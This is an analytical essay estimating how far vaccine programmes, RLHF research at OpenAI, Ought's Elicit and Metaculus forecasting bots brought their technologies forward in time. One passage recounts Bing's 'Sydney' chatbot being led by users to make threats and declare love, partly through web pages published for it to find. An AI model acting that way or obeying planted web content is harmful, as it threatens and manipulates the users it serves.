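Raising capacity from 2 billion courses to 3 billion saves almost 11 months and $2.4 trillion. That is about $220 billion for each month saved, well below the $1 trillion of monthly harm. The figure is lower partly because vaccinating a small group, such as the elderly and health workers, prevents much of the illness, so later courses prevent less. It is also lower because the model leaves out benefits after the 24th month. If all 3 billion courses of capacity had been ready in January, the benefit would have been $1.3 trillion higher.

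In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Tabarrok, who worked on the estimate, used it to calculate that the advance purchases were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from 2 billion courses to 3 billion. That increase is an assumption, because the model calculates the value of extra capacity but not how much of it the purchases caused. Tabarrok had also advised governments to spend more on vaccines. In testimony published as the Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, he credited Warp Speed with a significant part of the benefit, but certainly not all of it.

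More recent evaluations do not establish how much time the programme gained. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) compared $79.4 billion of worldwide development and delivery costs with the health and economic benefits. They found a return of between $60 and $809 per dollar, depending mainly on how one values a life. But they measured the benefits of the first year of vaccination against a year in which nobody received a vaccine. That comparison is roughly right if vaccines would otherwise have come a year later, but it greatly overstates the benefit of getting them sooner if the delay would have been only two months. They also left out the cost of research done before the pandemic.

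RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (2025), an opinion article, attributes $930 billion of extra US economic activity to the first year of vaccines and treatments combined. *Quantifying the economic gains associated with COVID-19 vaccination in the Canadian population* cites an estimate that getting vaccines six months later would have cost Canada 12.5 per cent of its GDP.

Each month gained was worth so much that governments could be confident the spending was worthwhile without knowing whether it gained two months or twenty. A funder of forecasting tools needs a better estimate of the time gained, unless there is a similarly strong case that each month is very valuable.

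### What carries over to software

Warp Speed's managers could specify their goal as 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by a certain date. Regulators and companies agreed in advance on what the trials had to measure. Forecasting tools come fairly close to this, because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, although the choice of test still matters. There is no equally accepted test for programs that check arguments. D'Souza and colleagues warn that without a detailed specification, it may be impossible to pay for success.

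Software also has a different bottleneck. Much of the vaccine money went on doses, plants and supplies, whereas finished software costs almost nothing to copy. Running it for millions of people takes computing power, but companies can rent that. A missing idea or users' distrust is more likely to hold up a reasoning tool. Tabarrok argues that money solves problems of scale more easily than problems of invention, and thinks Warp Speed made no scientific discoveries. So I would not use the prices in the table to estimate the cost of bringing software forward by a month.

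A funder also should not expect people working on AI tools to put in the same effort as the vaccine staff did. Tabarrok describes vaccine staff who felt that this was the key moment of their lives, and few people will feel that way about building a fact-checker.

Funders of AI tools can also overlap the steps, as the vaccine programmes did. A funder could pay for test questions, a data licence and a government department's security review while the tool is still in development. If the tool fails, that money is wasted, but if it works, the department may be able to adopt it in this January's software review instead of next year's. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) recommend something similar for vaccines in *Preparing for a Pandemic*. They argue that buyers who want speed should fund capacity directly and bear most of the risk, while leaving firms some reward for success.

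Backing several projects also makes sense for AI tools, but here too the projects may fail for the same reason. Five forecasting harnesses built on one general model may all fail because of the same weakness in that model. A funder might do better to replace one of them with a less promising project that works differently.

An advance market commitment could also deal with the risk that a general model makes a specialised tool unnecessary before it is finished. A foundation could promise to pay half the subscription for any argument checker that reaches an agreed standard, provided that newsrooms or ministries pay the other half. Kremer and colleagues call this kind of shared payment a market test, and they consider it most useful for products that are still far off. Their example is a malaria vaccine made unnecessary because genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes. If a general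 model makes the checker unnecessary, nobody subscribes and the foundation keeps its money, whereas a grant would already have been spent. The drawback is that a small team has to pay its engineers while they build the checker, so the foundation would probably have to offer some money up front as well, as the US government did for Moderna.

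## Training from human feedback: days or much more?

The vaccine programmes cost billions of dollars, but in software the best-documented dispute over time gained concerns the work of a few researchers at OpenAI. From 2017, they developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their output. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way. Paul Christiano, who started the RLHF project, guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that ChatGPT alone had brought it forward by two to four months and that at least half of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

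Both men mostly saw faster AI progress as harmful, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. So Christiano defended his work by arguing that it had sped up AI progress very little, whereas a funder defending a grant for forecasting tools would want to argue that the grant had sped up their development a lot.

### How RLHF works

RLHF suits tasks where people know a good result when they see one but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better of the two. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r:

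chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(r₁) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 50 per cent if the two clips have equal scores, and 73 per cent if clip 1 is a point ahead. The robot practised to raise its score from the reward model while the person kept comparing new clips. About an hour of human time was enough, because the reward model scored nearly all of the robot's behaviour.

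Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. This step, supervised fine-tuning, needs no reward model. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. They called the result InstructGPT.

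### From 2017 to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing it with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people from the start. He hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but this was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. An early prototype did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. He left at the start of 2021, a year before the InstructGPT paper.

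OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT using the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model was also newer, from the GPT-3.5 series.

Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. John Schulman, who led the work on it, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried it and "no one really raved about it". His colleagues were more interested in GPT-4, which had already finished training. If asked that autumn how much ChatGPT would change the field, its developers would probably have given a very low estimate.

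### Christiano's few days

Long after publishing his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano added a footnote estimating his own effect on AI progress, because people had read the post in such different ways. His wild guess was that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI from 2017 to 2020, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

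The two figures are consistent. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3 per cent of that is a little over four days. At 0.2 per cent it would be three days, and at 0.5 per cent about a week. This assumes that progress will be no faster when powerful AI arrives than it was in 2020. If the field is moving three times as fast by then, the advance shrinks to a day and a half, for the same reason that growth reduced the advance in the example of the ten researchers.

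The estimate covers Christiano's own contribution, including early work on training language models, rather than RLHF as a whole. It also measures how much sooner powerful AI will arrive, not how much sooner RLHF arrived. OpenAI could have had RLHF a year early and still brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, because RLHF is one ingredient among many. A funder of forecasting tools needs to know how much sooner the tools themselves would arrive, and neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated this for RLHF. Christiano said only that RLHF was bound to happen sooner or later, and that without his team, others would have done it once it mattered commercially.

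### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka replied to the post soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He credited RLHF with most of this, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others were about to do the same. GPT-3 had been out for over two years, and the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

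Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high until he learned how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano readily accepted that, and guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

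That is close to what the earlier model of research effort would give. With λ at 0.5, investing 2 to 5 per cent more for a year adds about 1 to 2.5 per cent to that year's progress, or four to nine days.

Christiano guessed that the whole ChatGPT release, including effects other than investment, brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go much more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does, so he weighted each dollar three to five times as heavily. Applying that weight to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for investment alone gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka attributed the rest of his estimate to the further investment that this money might attract and to a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

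By this point they agreed on the size of the investment, but their estimates still differed by at least a factor of two, and by as much as sixteen at the opposite ends of their ranges. Habryka admitted he was hugely uncertain about the weight of three to five. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up powerful AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on building it. When he read that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

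### How much credit there is to share out

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion because many other things had affected investment in AI, such as OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He wrote that the sources of variance have to add up to 100 per cent, "not 100000%". If each were credited on the same generous scale, the total would soon be far more than the amount by which investment could plausibly have differed.

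He later pointed out that this limit is looser than it sounds. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a quantity might vary. The variances of independent causes add up, but their effects partly cancel, because some push investment up while others push it down. Suppose the standard deviation of AI investment is $100 billion. If the effects simply added up, ten causes worth $10 billion each would account for all of it. Because the squares add up instead, it takes 100 such causes, since 100 × 10² = 100². Crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion therefore accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance.

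The limit still rules out some claims. Three independent events with effects of $70 billion each would have a combined variance of 3 × 70², or 14,700, which is more than the 10,000 available. But the limit gives little reason to doubt Habryka's figure, and Christiano said he was making the point to defend Habryka's original estimate.

A commenter on the post raised a case in which credits can properly add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders to exist, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, and together their effects add up to two companies. Similarly, suppose a forecasting tool needed both a foundation's grant and a data owner's agreement to license its records in order to arrive six months early. The foundation and the data owner can each truthfully claim to have brought the tool forward by six months. The world has still gained only six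 months, so anyone adding up the achievements of several funders would have to avoid counting the same six months twice.

### Would imitation have worked as well?

Much of the disagreement is about what OpenAI would have done without RLHF. Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT took off because ordinary people could easily talk to it and hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. They would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT.

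The InstructGPT experiments favour RLHF, though not overwhelmingly. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the version trained only by imitation about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that a good prompt made GPT-3's answers much better without extra training, and that imitation improved them further. RLHF added to these earlier gains, so a company without it would still have had them.

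OpenAI also sold two models that seem to offer a direct comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. One commenter, who used OpenAI's models most days, had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 than from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in small tests of conversation, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. The two models may also have differed in their training data.

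Even a perfect comparison would test only the last step of RLHF, because training 002 also relied on human ratings. One commenter argued that imitating a model's highest-rated answers is a form of reinforcement learning, but others objected to using the term that way. On the broad definition, 002 was already trained with a version of RLHF, so it is not evidence that OpenAI could have managed without RLHF.

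In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman gave a view between Christiano's and Habryka's. He thought that outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT by supervised fine-tuning, but that a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. They would have needed several rounds, with people editing the model's answers each time, which is a bit more like reinforcement learning.

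*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), published a month after the InstructGPT paper, tested another substitute, in which people wrote comments on a model's answers instead of ranking them. The model used the comments to rewrite each answer several times, and the researchers picked the best rewrites as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Larger models were much better at using such comments. In a test of removing offensive words from sentences, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the smallest 1 per cent. A laboratory could hardly have used this method in 2018, though it was a plausible alternative by 2022.

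### What Bing's chatbot showed

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users soon got it to make threats and declare its love for them, often under its internal codename, Sydney. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had used supervised fine-tuning and little or no RLHF. Habryka thought this was close to the experiment he and Christiano needed, because Microsoft had apparently used the next best method and he considered the result commercially unviable.

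One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply done the training badly, and that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers could have given a much better result. For example, Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early 2022 LaMDA chatbot did not, even though Google had trained LaMDA without RLHF.

Nobody can tell how much of Sydney's behaviour was due to the lack of RLHF, because it also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Microsoft was in a hurry, and reportedly released the chatbot after OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training. Sydney could search the web, so users could influence it by publishing pages for it to find. Its underlying model was an early version of GPT-4.

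Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the problem, and within weeks a Microsoft manager said that an update included models trained with RLHF. That counts somewhat in Habryka's favour. But by then Microsoft could get RLHF from its own partner, so using it was the obvious choice even if careful supervised training would also have worked.

One commenter suggested that RLHF might prevent many of a model's bad answers while doing little to improve its good ones. This would explain why users saw only a modest difference between 002 and 003 in ordinary use, and why a large company could not safely release a chatbot without RLHF. This seems the most likely reading of the evidence, and it means average test scores can understate how much a technique matters to a product. The same could be true of a forecasting tool. A ministry might stop using one after a single absurd forecast,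 however good its average Brier score was.

### Would someone else have built it?

The basic idea predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of research on learning from human ratings, and described their own contribution as making this approach work with modern neural networks and on much harder tasks. By 2019 other researchers had used human feedback to train systems for translation and dialogue.

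Christiano's main candidate for who would have done the work without him was Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who switched to language models after GPT-3. But Schulman told Manke that colleagues had used language models for summarisation, continuing the earlier feedback work, and that he joined because he saw potential in that whole line of research. If the RLHF project helped to recruit him, his interest is not good evidence of what would have happened without it. Another doubt came from Habryka, who thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would make AI much more profitable.

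Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams that were independent of Christiano's group, but these are hard to find because people moved between the laboratories. Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager, is Anthropic's chief executive, and Irving went to DeepMind. Google had built its own chatbots, but Schulman told Patel that they were mostly for fun, such as playing a character, and not much help with practical tasks.

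In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture responds directly to the argument that others would soon have done the same. It argues that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people are competing to find them, and that few researchers were working at the frontier before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. A small circle of players of AI Dungeon, a text game, knew about this technique for a few years before it spread. Such a long delay for a trick so easy to copy should make evaluators wary of assuming that someone else would have had an obvious idea within months.

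Conjecture's other argument, that small early gains have large effects later because progress is exponential, is weaker. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 1 per cent to it today. The gap in capability widens over time, because it remains 1 per cent of a growing number. But every later level of capability arrives about five days sooner, whether it is one year away or ten. The discovery would save more time only if it also raised the rate of growth, for example by attracting investors, as Habryka thinks ChatGPT did.

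Conjecture also warned that the accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did. This is a fair point. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by four days, and none of their work overlapped, it would arrive more than a year sooner.

Later training methods suggest that the exact recipe was fairly easy to replace. Christiano recalled that while he and his colleagues were developing RLHF, they discussed the possibility that future models might predict people's judgements well enough to make collecting them unnecessary. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human comparisons with an AI model's. The following year, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But both methods still learn from comparisons between answers,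 and their inventors already knew that RLHF worked. They show that other methods were possible, but not that anyone would have found them by 2022 without OpenAI's example.

### How the same $10 billion can mean days or months

The table starts from Christiano's conversion of $10 billion into one to two weeks, changes one assumption at a time, and scales the result in proportion.

| Assumption | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
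|---|---|
| Total AI investment is $200–500 billion | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Each extra dollar counts three to five times as much | 3 to 10 weeks |
| Total AI investment is only $50 billion | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Investment would have risen anyway four months later | 2 to 5 days |

The $50 billion is a guess by a commenter who doubted that the large technology companies could spend as much as Habryka supposed. It covers only those companies, and if the total really was that small, the $10 billion might need to be lowered too.

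The four months in the last row are roughly the time from ChatGPT to GPT-4, when Christiano thought the public would have caught on anyway. If so, ChatGPT brought only four months of extra investment. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and suggested asking how many dollars moved how far forward in time. That question would also be better for a funder whose grant attracts private investors to forecasting tools, since the investors might have come a few months later without the grant.

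The range in the table comes entirely from judgements about the counterfactual and the value of a dollar, and neither man had much data on either. Christiano thought they disagreed because he generally expects fundamentals to decide how a technology develops, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and particular events. People with Christiano's outlook will therefore tend to estimate that work brought a technology forward by less time than people with Habryka's outlook would, whatever case they study. A funder should get estimates from people with both outlooks before the work starts. Habryka and Christiano had discussed RLHF several times before ChatGPT came out, but when they argued about it afterwards, Habryka had to recall Christiano's predictions from memory and said he might have them wrong.

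## Ought and Elicit: a grant-funded research assistant and the products that followed

While Paul Christiano was developing RLHF at OpenAI, he also gave money to Ought, a non-profit laboratory that wanted AI to help people think. Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and summarises them. Researchers were using it by December 2021. Google launched Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI launched a tool with the same name in February 2025. Both search the web for several minutes and write a report with citations. Compared with these tools, Ought was three years early. But other specialised literature tools appeared long before 2024, and compared with them, Ought was perhaps a year or two early with Elicit's first functions and hardly early at all with a later one.

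### From checking arguments to finding papers

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought, which was still new when the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000 in May 2018. According to *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy considered this kind of research important and neglected, and trusted Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was excited by the plan.

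Ought wanted to know whether people could do complicated thinking in small pieces, with each person seeing only one. It called this factored cognition. If it worked, people could supervise an AI system's reasoning one step at a time, even when the whole argument was too long for anyone to follow. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments. In one experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

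Elicit began as a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes a version in which forecasters broke a question into parts, gave probabilities for ranges of outcomes and saw the curve that these implied. That December, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited forecasters to try features that used GPT-3 to find datasets and think-tank publications. Ought later explained that the research behind many forecasts held them back more than the forecasting software did. It turned to literature reviews, which about 30 per cent of the researchers signing up had said they most needed help with.

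Ought did not yet intend to build a literature tool in 2018, so nobody could have estimated then how far the first grant would bring one forward.

### How Elicit works

Ought (2022) describes how Elicit handled a research question in April 2022, such as whether creatine improves cognition. Elicit took the keywords from the question and fetched the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 matches in Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers. Two language models ranked these by relevance, and Elicit put the top eight papers in a table, one per row. A version of GPT-3 that Ought had trained on about 2,000 examples then wrote a sentence for each paper on what its abstract implied about the question.

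The researcher could add columns to the table, such as the number of participants or the dose. To fill in some of the cells, Elicit gave GPT-3 an extract from the paper and a question, with an instruction to answer "not mentioned" if the extract did not contain the answer. The researcher could also star good papers, and Elicit would follow the citations to and from them to find more. Each step was small enough for the researcher to check, an idea Ought carried over from the film-review experiments.

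Screening means deciding which papers meet the rules for a review, such as a rule to include only randomised trials in adults. In 2022 Elicit could label the randomised trials and filter by study type, but the user did the rest of the screening. According to the UBC Wiki, Elicit launched a feature for full systematic reviews in February 2025. It suggests screening criteria, extracts data from the papers and their tables, and shows the supporting quotations. Elicit claims the feature cuts the time for a review by up to 80 per cent without loss of accuracy.

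Early Elicit made many mistakes. Ought told users to think of its output as 80 to 90 per cent accurate. In 2023 the librarian Aaron Tay, who had used Elicit since December 2021, guessed that a newer feature, which combined the top four papers into one answer, was about 70 per cent accurate. Both figures are rough estimates.

### What the grants paid for

*Ought — General Support (2020)* records two more grants from Open Philanthropy to Ought, of $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020. The $3.8 million in new donations that Ought (2020) announced that February includes both grants and $900,000 from Christiano. The EA Forum lists a further $5 million from the Future Fund by July 2022, and nearly $800,000 in all from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Without double counting, the donations come to about $10 million, the same as the hypothetical grant for ten researchers.

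The Future Fund began making grants in 2022, when Elicit was already in use. About $5 million therefore paid for everything up to the launch, including the experiments and the forecasting tool. If that spending brought a literature tool forward by a year, each month gained cost about $0.4 million, compared with about $8 million in the hypothetical field of 100 researchers.

Ought probably did better because hardly anyone else was working on such a tool. The comparison is also biased in Ought's favor, since people study Elicit because it succeeded. A fair cost estimate would include grants to similar projects that failed. Ought's own forecasting software might be one of these, since Ought stopped maintaining part of it, a programming library called Ergo.

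In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of the staff moved there. Ought kept a stake in the company, which had raised $9 million from investors (Ought 2023). In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. Some of this $31 million might otherwise have gone to Elicit's rivals.

### When others offered the same thing

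OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, about 18 months before Tay first tried Elicit. Developers built more than 300 applications on it in that period and soon after. Yet in early 2022, according to its builders Byun and Stuhlmüller, Elicit was the only research assistant using a large language model of this kind. That suggests the tool would not have appeared as soon as the models could support it. But Ought had early access to GPT-3, which OpenAI did not open to everyone until November 2021, so potential rivals had a late start.

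Rivals soon appeared. By April 2023 Tay could list SciSpace, Consensus, Zeta Alpha and the brand-new Scite Assistant as similar tools, and some tools of this kind came out before Bing's chatbot, which was released that February. If one of these would have filled the gap without Elicit, then Elicit brought forward tools for finding and summarising papers by about 10 to 16 months. The advance was longer if the rivals copied Elicit, and shorter if Elicit's head start discouraged others from building similar tools.

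The large laboratories were also close to building a similar tool. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, an experimental version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources. Three months later DeepMind published a model that supported its answers with quotations. Neither company turned this work into a tool for researchers at the time. Bing's chatbot and the search engine Perplexity then gave the public answers with citations, but they searched the whole web and, as Tay found, did not always limit their sources to scholarly papers when asked.

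The table of papers was harder to replace. Tay called it a "killer feature" in April 2023, at least a year after Elicit first offered it. By then anyone could paste an abstract into ChatGPT and ask for the number of participants, but doing this for 50 papers was tedious. Elicit plausibly brought this feature forward by one to two years, although the upper end is a guess.

Elicit deserves little credit for bringing screening tools forward. Its screening feature came out in the same month as OpenAI's Deep Research and two months after Google's. These general tools do not normally show a decision on every paper, so a careful reviewer might still need Elicit. But reviewers had been using machine learning to help with screening since the 2010s, in programs such as Rayyan.

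| Function | In Elicit by | Months before Google's and OpenAI's tools | Likely advance, allowing for other specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising papers | December 2021 | 36 and 38 | 10 to 16 months |
| Extracting findings into a table | March 2022 | 33 and 35 | 1 to 2 years |
| Screening for a review | February 2025 | −2 and 0 | A few months at most |

### Accuracy against the general tools

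*AstaBench* (2025) includes a test in which AI tools write long, cited answers to questions about computer science research. Elicit scored 85.5, SciSpace 84.6, OpenAI's Deep Research 79.4 and Perplexity's equivalent 67.3. The margins of error are 1 to 2 points, so Elicit was clearly ahead of OpenAI but level with SciSpace. If Elicit had closed at the time, researchers could have switched to SciSpace and got answers that scored almost as high on this test.

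The same test included general models in a simple loop, where the model searches, reads the results and decides what to do next. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78.3 this way, 7 points below Elicit. SciSpace also used Claude Sonnet 4, so its harness seems to have added about 6 points.

In the simple loop, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 53.3, and its GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 70.1. At that rate of about 1.5 points a month, Elicit's 7-point lead would be worth less than five months. I would not trust the rate very far, since the newer but smaller GPT-5 mini scored only 26.7. Still, a lead of a few months in October 2025 is much shorter than the three years between the launches. The test is also weak evidence about tables or screening, where Elicit's customers may see more of a difference.

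### What lasted

Elicit kept growing. Ought's spring 2022 plan, *Elicit*, reported 1,500 monthly users. The tool had about 10,000 by that August, over 200,000 in 2023 according to Elicit, and over 400,000 in February 2025. A March 2026 copy of its homepage, kept by the Longterm Wiki, mentions more than 5 million researchers, which is probably everyone who has ever signed up.

Most of these people started using Elicit after it had competitors. The benefit was much smaller while it had almost none. Users told Ought in August 2022 that Elicit saved them one or two hours a week, but that can hardly have been true of all 10,000, since only about a tenth of users that spring had opened it on more than five days a month. If a tenth of the 10,000 saved an hour and a half each week, the weekly total was 1,500 hours, equal to the full-time work of about 40 people. That is a respectable result for a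 team of eight, though nobody had run a controlled trial to confirm the savings.

Ought's methods have lasted less well. *Iterated Decomposition*, its January 2023 paper, describes how developers can start with a simple set of steps, compare the results with correct answers, find the step that failed and split it further. It also reports that splitting up the work helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Newer general models can read whole papers at once, so much of that benefit has gone. The specially trained versions of GPT-3 were usable only until January 2024, when OpenAI retired the underlying models. Elicit could reuse the 2,000 training examples, but a newer model may not need them.

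Ought also hoped to persuade the laboratories to train AI on its reasoning steps instead of its final results, and it had some success in getting their attention. In August 2022 it named Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind as someone interested in factored cognition. Three months later, Uesato and colleagues published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which found that feedback on final answers produced correct answers with little labelling, while feedback on steps helped when the reasoning itself had to be sound. OpenAI researchers later cited Ought's essay on the subject in their work on mathematics. William Saunders, an early Ought engineer, had by then worked on WebGPT.

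Despite interest from a few researchers, OpenAI trained Deep Research end to end, by reinforcement learning on whole browsing tasks, which is close to the opposite of what Ought recommended. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) questions the common belief that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from individual steps. The laboratories reached a similar product by another route, and there is no sign that Ought made it arrive sooner.

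Ought's larger plan for Elicit is also unfinished. Ought planned for Elicit to automate many research tasks by 2023, let users build their own workflows in 2024, and help with any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions from 2025. In a February 2025 announcement, Elicit still described expanding beyond academic research as the next step. It has since added Skills, which, according to Simplify, let research teams save and share workflows. In 2026 Elicit is still mainly a tool for scientific research, and it presents itself as a more accurate alternative to general chatbots.

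### Would researchers have had it anyway?

Ought's supporters can point to researchers who had a useful tool in 2022 and would otherwise have searched Google Scholar by keyword. Those researchers benefited even if every general model now does the job better. Early users also taught Ought what a literature tool should do, and its rivals may have learned from the resulting tool.

A sceptic could argue persuasively that Elicit makes little difference today, because the laboratories had working prototypes by early 2022, commercial rivals arrived within about a year, and general models were always going to catch up. The argument is weaker for 2022, when a doctoral student with 300 papers to sort could not use a prototype inside OpenAI.

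The advance was probably real but reached few people while it lasted. The best test would be rivals' dated product plans. If Consensus or SciSpace designed its tool before seeing Elicit, the table's one-year estimate is about right or too high. If they began by copying Elicit, the advance could be much longer. Elicit's subscription records would help assess the years after 2024, because researchers who paid for Elicit before OpenAI launched Deep Research, had access to both, and kept paying must have found something in Elicit that Deep Research lacked. A randomised trial could measure the difference by giving reviewers the same question and either Elicit or a current general model, then comparing the hours they took and the studies they missed.

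## Specialised AI forecasters against general models in the Metaculus tournaments

We have much better evidence of how far specialised tools lead general models for AI forecasters than for Elicit, where we have only launch dates and one accuracy test. Since mid-2024, Metaculus has run seasonal tournaments in which specialised bots and plain general models answer the same questions. From the results, it estimates that a good harness is worth nine months of general progress, though other reasonable assumptions give anything from four to twenty months. These figures are for the best bots as a group, and the best single bot's lead is probably no more than a few weeks longer.

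### Bots, professionals and plain baselines

In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. Because the events had not happened yet, no bot could have learned the outcomes in training or looked them up. Outside developers entered 111 bots and competed for $50,000 in prizes on the 297 questions that counted. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss their forecasts, which the bots could not see.

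Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own as baselines. Each searches for news, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, gets five forecasts from a general model and submits a combination of them. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. All 65 share this prompt, so differences between them come mostly from the models.

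Even a baseline therefore has a small harness. Someone who types the question into a chatbot once, without a search, would probably do worse, so a specialised bot's lead over that person would be longer than over the baseline.

### Testing the nine months

Metaculus based its estimate on the fall 2025 tournament, where the top five harnessed bots beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. General models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would take 5.6 to 12.2 months to close the gap, or 8.9 months for a gap of 8 points.

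Metaculus puts the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 at about 16 points, and OpenAI released the two models 18 months apart. That works out at 0.89 points a month, which is consistent with the 0.9 figure.

Other pairs of models give a different rate. Among the plain bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 results, o3 (April 2025) averaged 8.5 points and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) averaged 11.3 on its high reasoning setting. That is a gain of only 0.4 points a month, so a gap of 8 points equals 20 months of progress. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.1 but scored lower. The margins of error on these averages are 3 or 4 points either way, so a trend drawn through a few recent models could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

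Luck also makes the gap look bigger than it is, because the top five bots in any season got there partly by luck. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the top ten in spring 2026 averaged about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 40 equally good bots entered a tournament with errors of that size, the top five would finish about 3.5 points above their true level. The real bots were not equally good, so 3.5 points is close to the most that luck could have added. Subtracting it from the 8-point gap leaves 4.5 points, or five months.

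The choice of baseline matters almost as much as the harness. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.6 points on its standard reasoning setting, nearly 7 fewer than on the high setting with the same prompt and news source. At 0.9 points a month, that difference equals seven and a half months. A developer who compares a harness on the high setting with a plain bot on the standard one could therefore find a lead of that length even if the harness adds nothing.

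| Assumption | Gap in points | General progress per month | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the reported gap | 8 | 0.9 | 9 months |
| Low end of the gap | 5 | 0.9 | 6 months |
| High end of the gap | 11 | 0.9 | 12 months |
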